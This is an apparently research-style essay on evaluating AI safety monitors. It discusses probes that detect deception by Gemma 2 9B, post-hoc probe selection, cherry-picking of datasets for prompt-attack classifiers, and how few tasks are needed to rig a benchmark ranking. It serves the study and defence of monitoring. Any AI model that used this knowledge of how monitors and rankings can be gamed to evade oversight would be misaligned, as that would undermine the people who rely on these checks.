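In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) compare choosing a single probe for all datasets with choosing a separate probe for each. Their probes detect deception by Gemma 2 9B. To train a probe, they present the same factual statement as the model's response twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive. The probe learns to predict from the activations which instruction preceded the statement.

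Different wordings of the two instructions produce different probes. Across 2,000 probes, the wording explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. Natarajan and colleagues therefore wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as white lies, concealment and forgery, along with more general wordings. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets:

| Probe | Mean AUC | Gain | Results used to choose it |
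|---|---:|---:|---|
| Baseline wording from earlier work | 0.689 | – | None |
| One probe for all ten datasets | 0.721 | +0.032 | Samples from three of the ten datasets |
| Best probe for each dataset | 0.797 | +0.108 | The results on that dataset |

Choosing a probe for each dataset improved results on all ten. The smallest gain was 0.001, on a dataset where the model tries to convince a user of something, and the largest was 0.323, on one where it lies under pressure about facts it knows.

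The 0.108 is an upper limit on what these probes could achieve if someone always picked the best one for each dataset. It is not evidence of generalization, because picking the best probe requires labeled examples from that dataset, which a developer facing a new kind of deception doesn't have. Even as an upper limit, it is probably a little high, since the best of 16 scores on a small dataset is partly luck.

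Improvement on all ten datasets is also weak evidence of breadth. Choosing the best of Fomin's seven settings separately for each dataset gives a similar result. Mean accuracy is then 85.8%, 5.2 points above his default, and accuracy rises on 16 of the 17 datasets. It cannot fall on any, because the default is one of the seven settings. The best single setting raises mean accuracy by only 0.8 points and does worse than the default on six datasets.

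The 0.032 gain is much closer to a held-out result, but it is not entirely held out, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the single probe using 50 responses from each of three evaluation datasets. They did not test it on those responses, but the datasets still influenced the choice. One of the three has only 54 responses, so four would have been left for testing. The mean gain on the other seven datasets would be a better estimate.

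Natarajan and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether the choice of probe depends on luck. In the first, they split each dataset in half and picked the best probe on one half. That probe also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. This shows that the differences between probes are partly real, but because both halves come from the same dataset, it doesn't show whether the best probe would also come first on a different dataset.

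In the second experiment, Natarajan and colleagues generated new datasets for the 16 types of deception and tested whether the matching probe did best. The matching probe beat the baseline on 12 of the 16 (p = 0.08 in a two-sided sign test) and ranked in the top three on eight. The researchers take this to suggest that developers who know the type of deception in advance could reach the upper limit. The results suggest that knowing the type often helps, but not that it would produce a gain of 0.108 on the original datasets. To test that, someone could assign a type to each of the ten datasets from its description alone, before looking at any scores.

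### How four datasets can change the winner

The choice of datasets can matter as much as the choice of settings. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ranked 13 forecasting methods on a broad collection of datasets, then searched for smaller selections that favoured each method. Forecasting papers typically use three to six datasets. With four, a researcher could present 46% of the methods as the best and 77% as among the top three. With three, the figures rise to 54% and 92%. With six, 77% of the methods could still make the top three. They estimate that going from three datasets to six cuts the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%.

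These percentages count the methods for which at least one favourable selection exists. They therefore measure what a determined cherry-picker could do, not how often a selection made in good faith would mislead.

Fomin compares three probes as safety classifiers on 17 datasets. The autoencoder probe has the lowest mean by far, but it comes first on Jayavibhav, Deepset, Enron and WildJailbreak. A paper that used only those four datasets could report a mean gain of 3.9 points over the standard probe. The neural network comes first on AdvBench, Mosscap, HarmBench and SoftAge. Its mean over all 17 datasets is lower than the standard probe's, but its mean is higher in 52% of the 2,380 possible selections of four, so a researcher who picked four datasets at random would rank these two probes wrongly about half the time.

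### Mean scores and win rates

Oh's breakdown point measures how many tasks one would have to remove to change a ranking. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) ask how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a model in first place. They treat tasks as voters and models as candidates, so training on a task is like bribing a voter.

Under the mean, the cheapest strategy is to train on the tasks with the most room for improvement. If G_(1) is the largest possible gain on any task, G_(2) the next largest and so on, the developer needs the smallest k for which

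G_(1) + … + G_(k) ≥ m × (leader's mean − own mean),

where m is the number of tasks. Under the mean win rate, even a huge improvement on one task can do no more than put the model first there, so the developer has to target many more tasks.

Gordienko and colleagues calculated the required number for every model on two leaderboards. MMLU had 22 models and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, had 4,507. The table gives the median number of tasks:

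| Rule for ranking models | MMLU (57 tasks) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The mean win rate is clearly the hardest to manipulate on both leaderboards. But a paper that counts the tasks on which one new method beats one baseline is using something closer to pairwise majority, which requires a model to match or beat each rival on at least half the tasks. Pairwise majority is much more robust than the mean on MMLU but slightly less robust on BIG-Bench Hard, so counting tasks is not always harder to manipulate than averaging.

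On MOOD, training on a single task could change which model has the higher mean without changing which one wins on most tasks. Upgrade A leads the guard model by a total of 55.1 points over the seven tasks. If the guard model's developer trained it on the insecure code set and its recall there rose from zero to 100%, the guard model would have the higher mean. But it would lead on only two of the seven tasks, insecure code and hidden tool calls, and would have to overtake upgrade A on two more to win a majority.

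Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that assuming perfect scores after training is generous. Their assumption that training on some tasks never hurts the others is generous too. Most models on a leaderboard are also far from first place. Training on five or fewer MMLU subjects would be enough for three models (14%) to rank first under the mean and one (5%) under the mean win rate. Each count includes the model already in first place.

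HELM, a collection of language model benchmarks, first ranked models by win rate because its tasks used different metrics. A new version in 2025 switched to mean scores, partly because a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison and partly because small differences in scores could change it. Win rates make more sense for a leaderboard where many developers compete than for a paper comparing two monitors.

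### Safeguards from medical reviews

Medical reviewers have long worried that researchers are more likely to publish favourable results. Three of their safeguards translate readily into rules for classifier papers:

| Safeguard in medicine | Rule for classifier papers |
|---|---|
| A protocol written in advance | Before scoring the new method, publish a dated list of the held-out tasks, metrics, settings and main summary |
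| Eligibility rules for studies | State rules for including datasets that another team could apply and get the same list |
| A check for missing results | List every eligible task without a published result, give the reason, and work out whether it could change the conclusion |

A protocol limits researchers' freedom to change the question after seeing the results. In 2011, Cochrane clarified that its reviewers should describe their search methods in the protocol, even if they leave out the line-by-line search terms. The protocol for a classifier paper could likewise describe how the researchers will find datasets, in addition to naming the ones they already know. It should also fix the method for choosing a layer or a threshold. For example, "the layer with the best accuracy on the training datasets" is an acceptable rule because it does not use held-out results.

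Training slides from Cochrane (2021) recommend limiting a synthesis, where possible, to studies that reviewers could identify before anyone knew the results. Classifier researchers can rarely meet this standard with public benchmarks, because they often know where the baseline is weak. They could come closer by committing to test on a benchmark's next release.

Other areas of machine learning already use written eligibility rules. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026), a study of forecasting models, gives four criteria for its 30 datasets: public availability, a range of domains, sufficient length and use in earlier benchmarks. These criteria make the selection easier to understand, but many other sets of 30 would also meet them. A stricter rule for prompt attacks might include every public English dataset released before a given date with at least 500 examples. This could still admit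 several closely related datasets, so the researcher would also have to group them.

The third safeguard is ROB-ME ("Risk Of Bias due to Missing Evidence"), a tool that Page, Sterne and colleagues (2023) presented in *ROB-ME*. According to Cochrane, reviewers using it choose which meta-analyses to assess, identify eligible studies whose results are missing, consider whether whole studies may be missing, and judge the risk of bias in each meta-analysis. They rate that risk as low risk, some concerns or high risk. *Investigation of Risk Of Bias due to Unreported and SelecTively included results* explains that reviewers can find missing results by comparing what researchers planned to measure with what they reported.

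Missing results can mislead readers when they are missing because a method failed. Fomin has no results for PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard on attacks through tools because neither can read tool descriptions. He tested only 299 LLMail examples on his largest model because testing more would have taken too much compute. Neither reason depends on how well the detector did. But he also left out a fifth version of the judge, which reasoned step by step, because it never produced a readable verdict on the attacks. Fomin disclosed this omission; otherwise, such judges would have looked more reliable than they are.

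A missing result could change some summaries more easily than others. Suppose MOOD had an eighth eligible task that nobody reported. Upgrade B's mean gain would fall below zero only if it lost more than 47.6 points on that task, but any loss would mean it no longer improved every task. Upgrade A's lead over B would be reversed if B beat A by more than 7.5 points on the missing task. Readers can calculate these thresholds without knowing the missing result, as long as they know that a task is missing.

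### Exploratory work

Many researchers would object that they cannot fix their tasks in advance. They often discover a weakness while testing, build a dataset to study it, and then change the method. A protocol written at the start would have omitted the most interesting task. Forbidding such additions would make safety research worse. New jailbreaks also appear too quickly for a benchmark to stay fixed.

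Researchers can explore freely and still label what they did. A results table can show which tasks were in the original plan, which were added later and why, and how many versions of the method the team tried. The main summary should then either use only the planned tasks or be labeled exploratory. A team can support a stronger claim by keeping one task family untouched until the method is final.

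Every mention of a post-hoc oracle gain needs to include that label. Natarajan and colleagues accurately call their 0.108 gain a "post-hoc oracle" result in the abstract, but in the conclusion they write that they "achieved" it across ten datasets and don't repeat the label. Someone who reads only the conclusion could easily expect the same gain on a new dataset.
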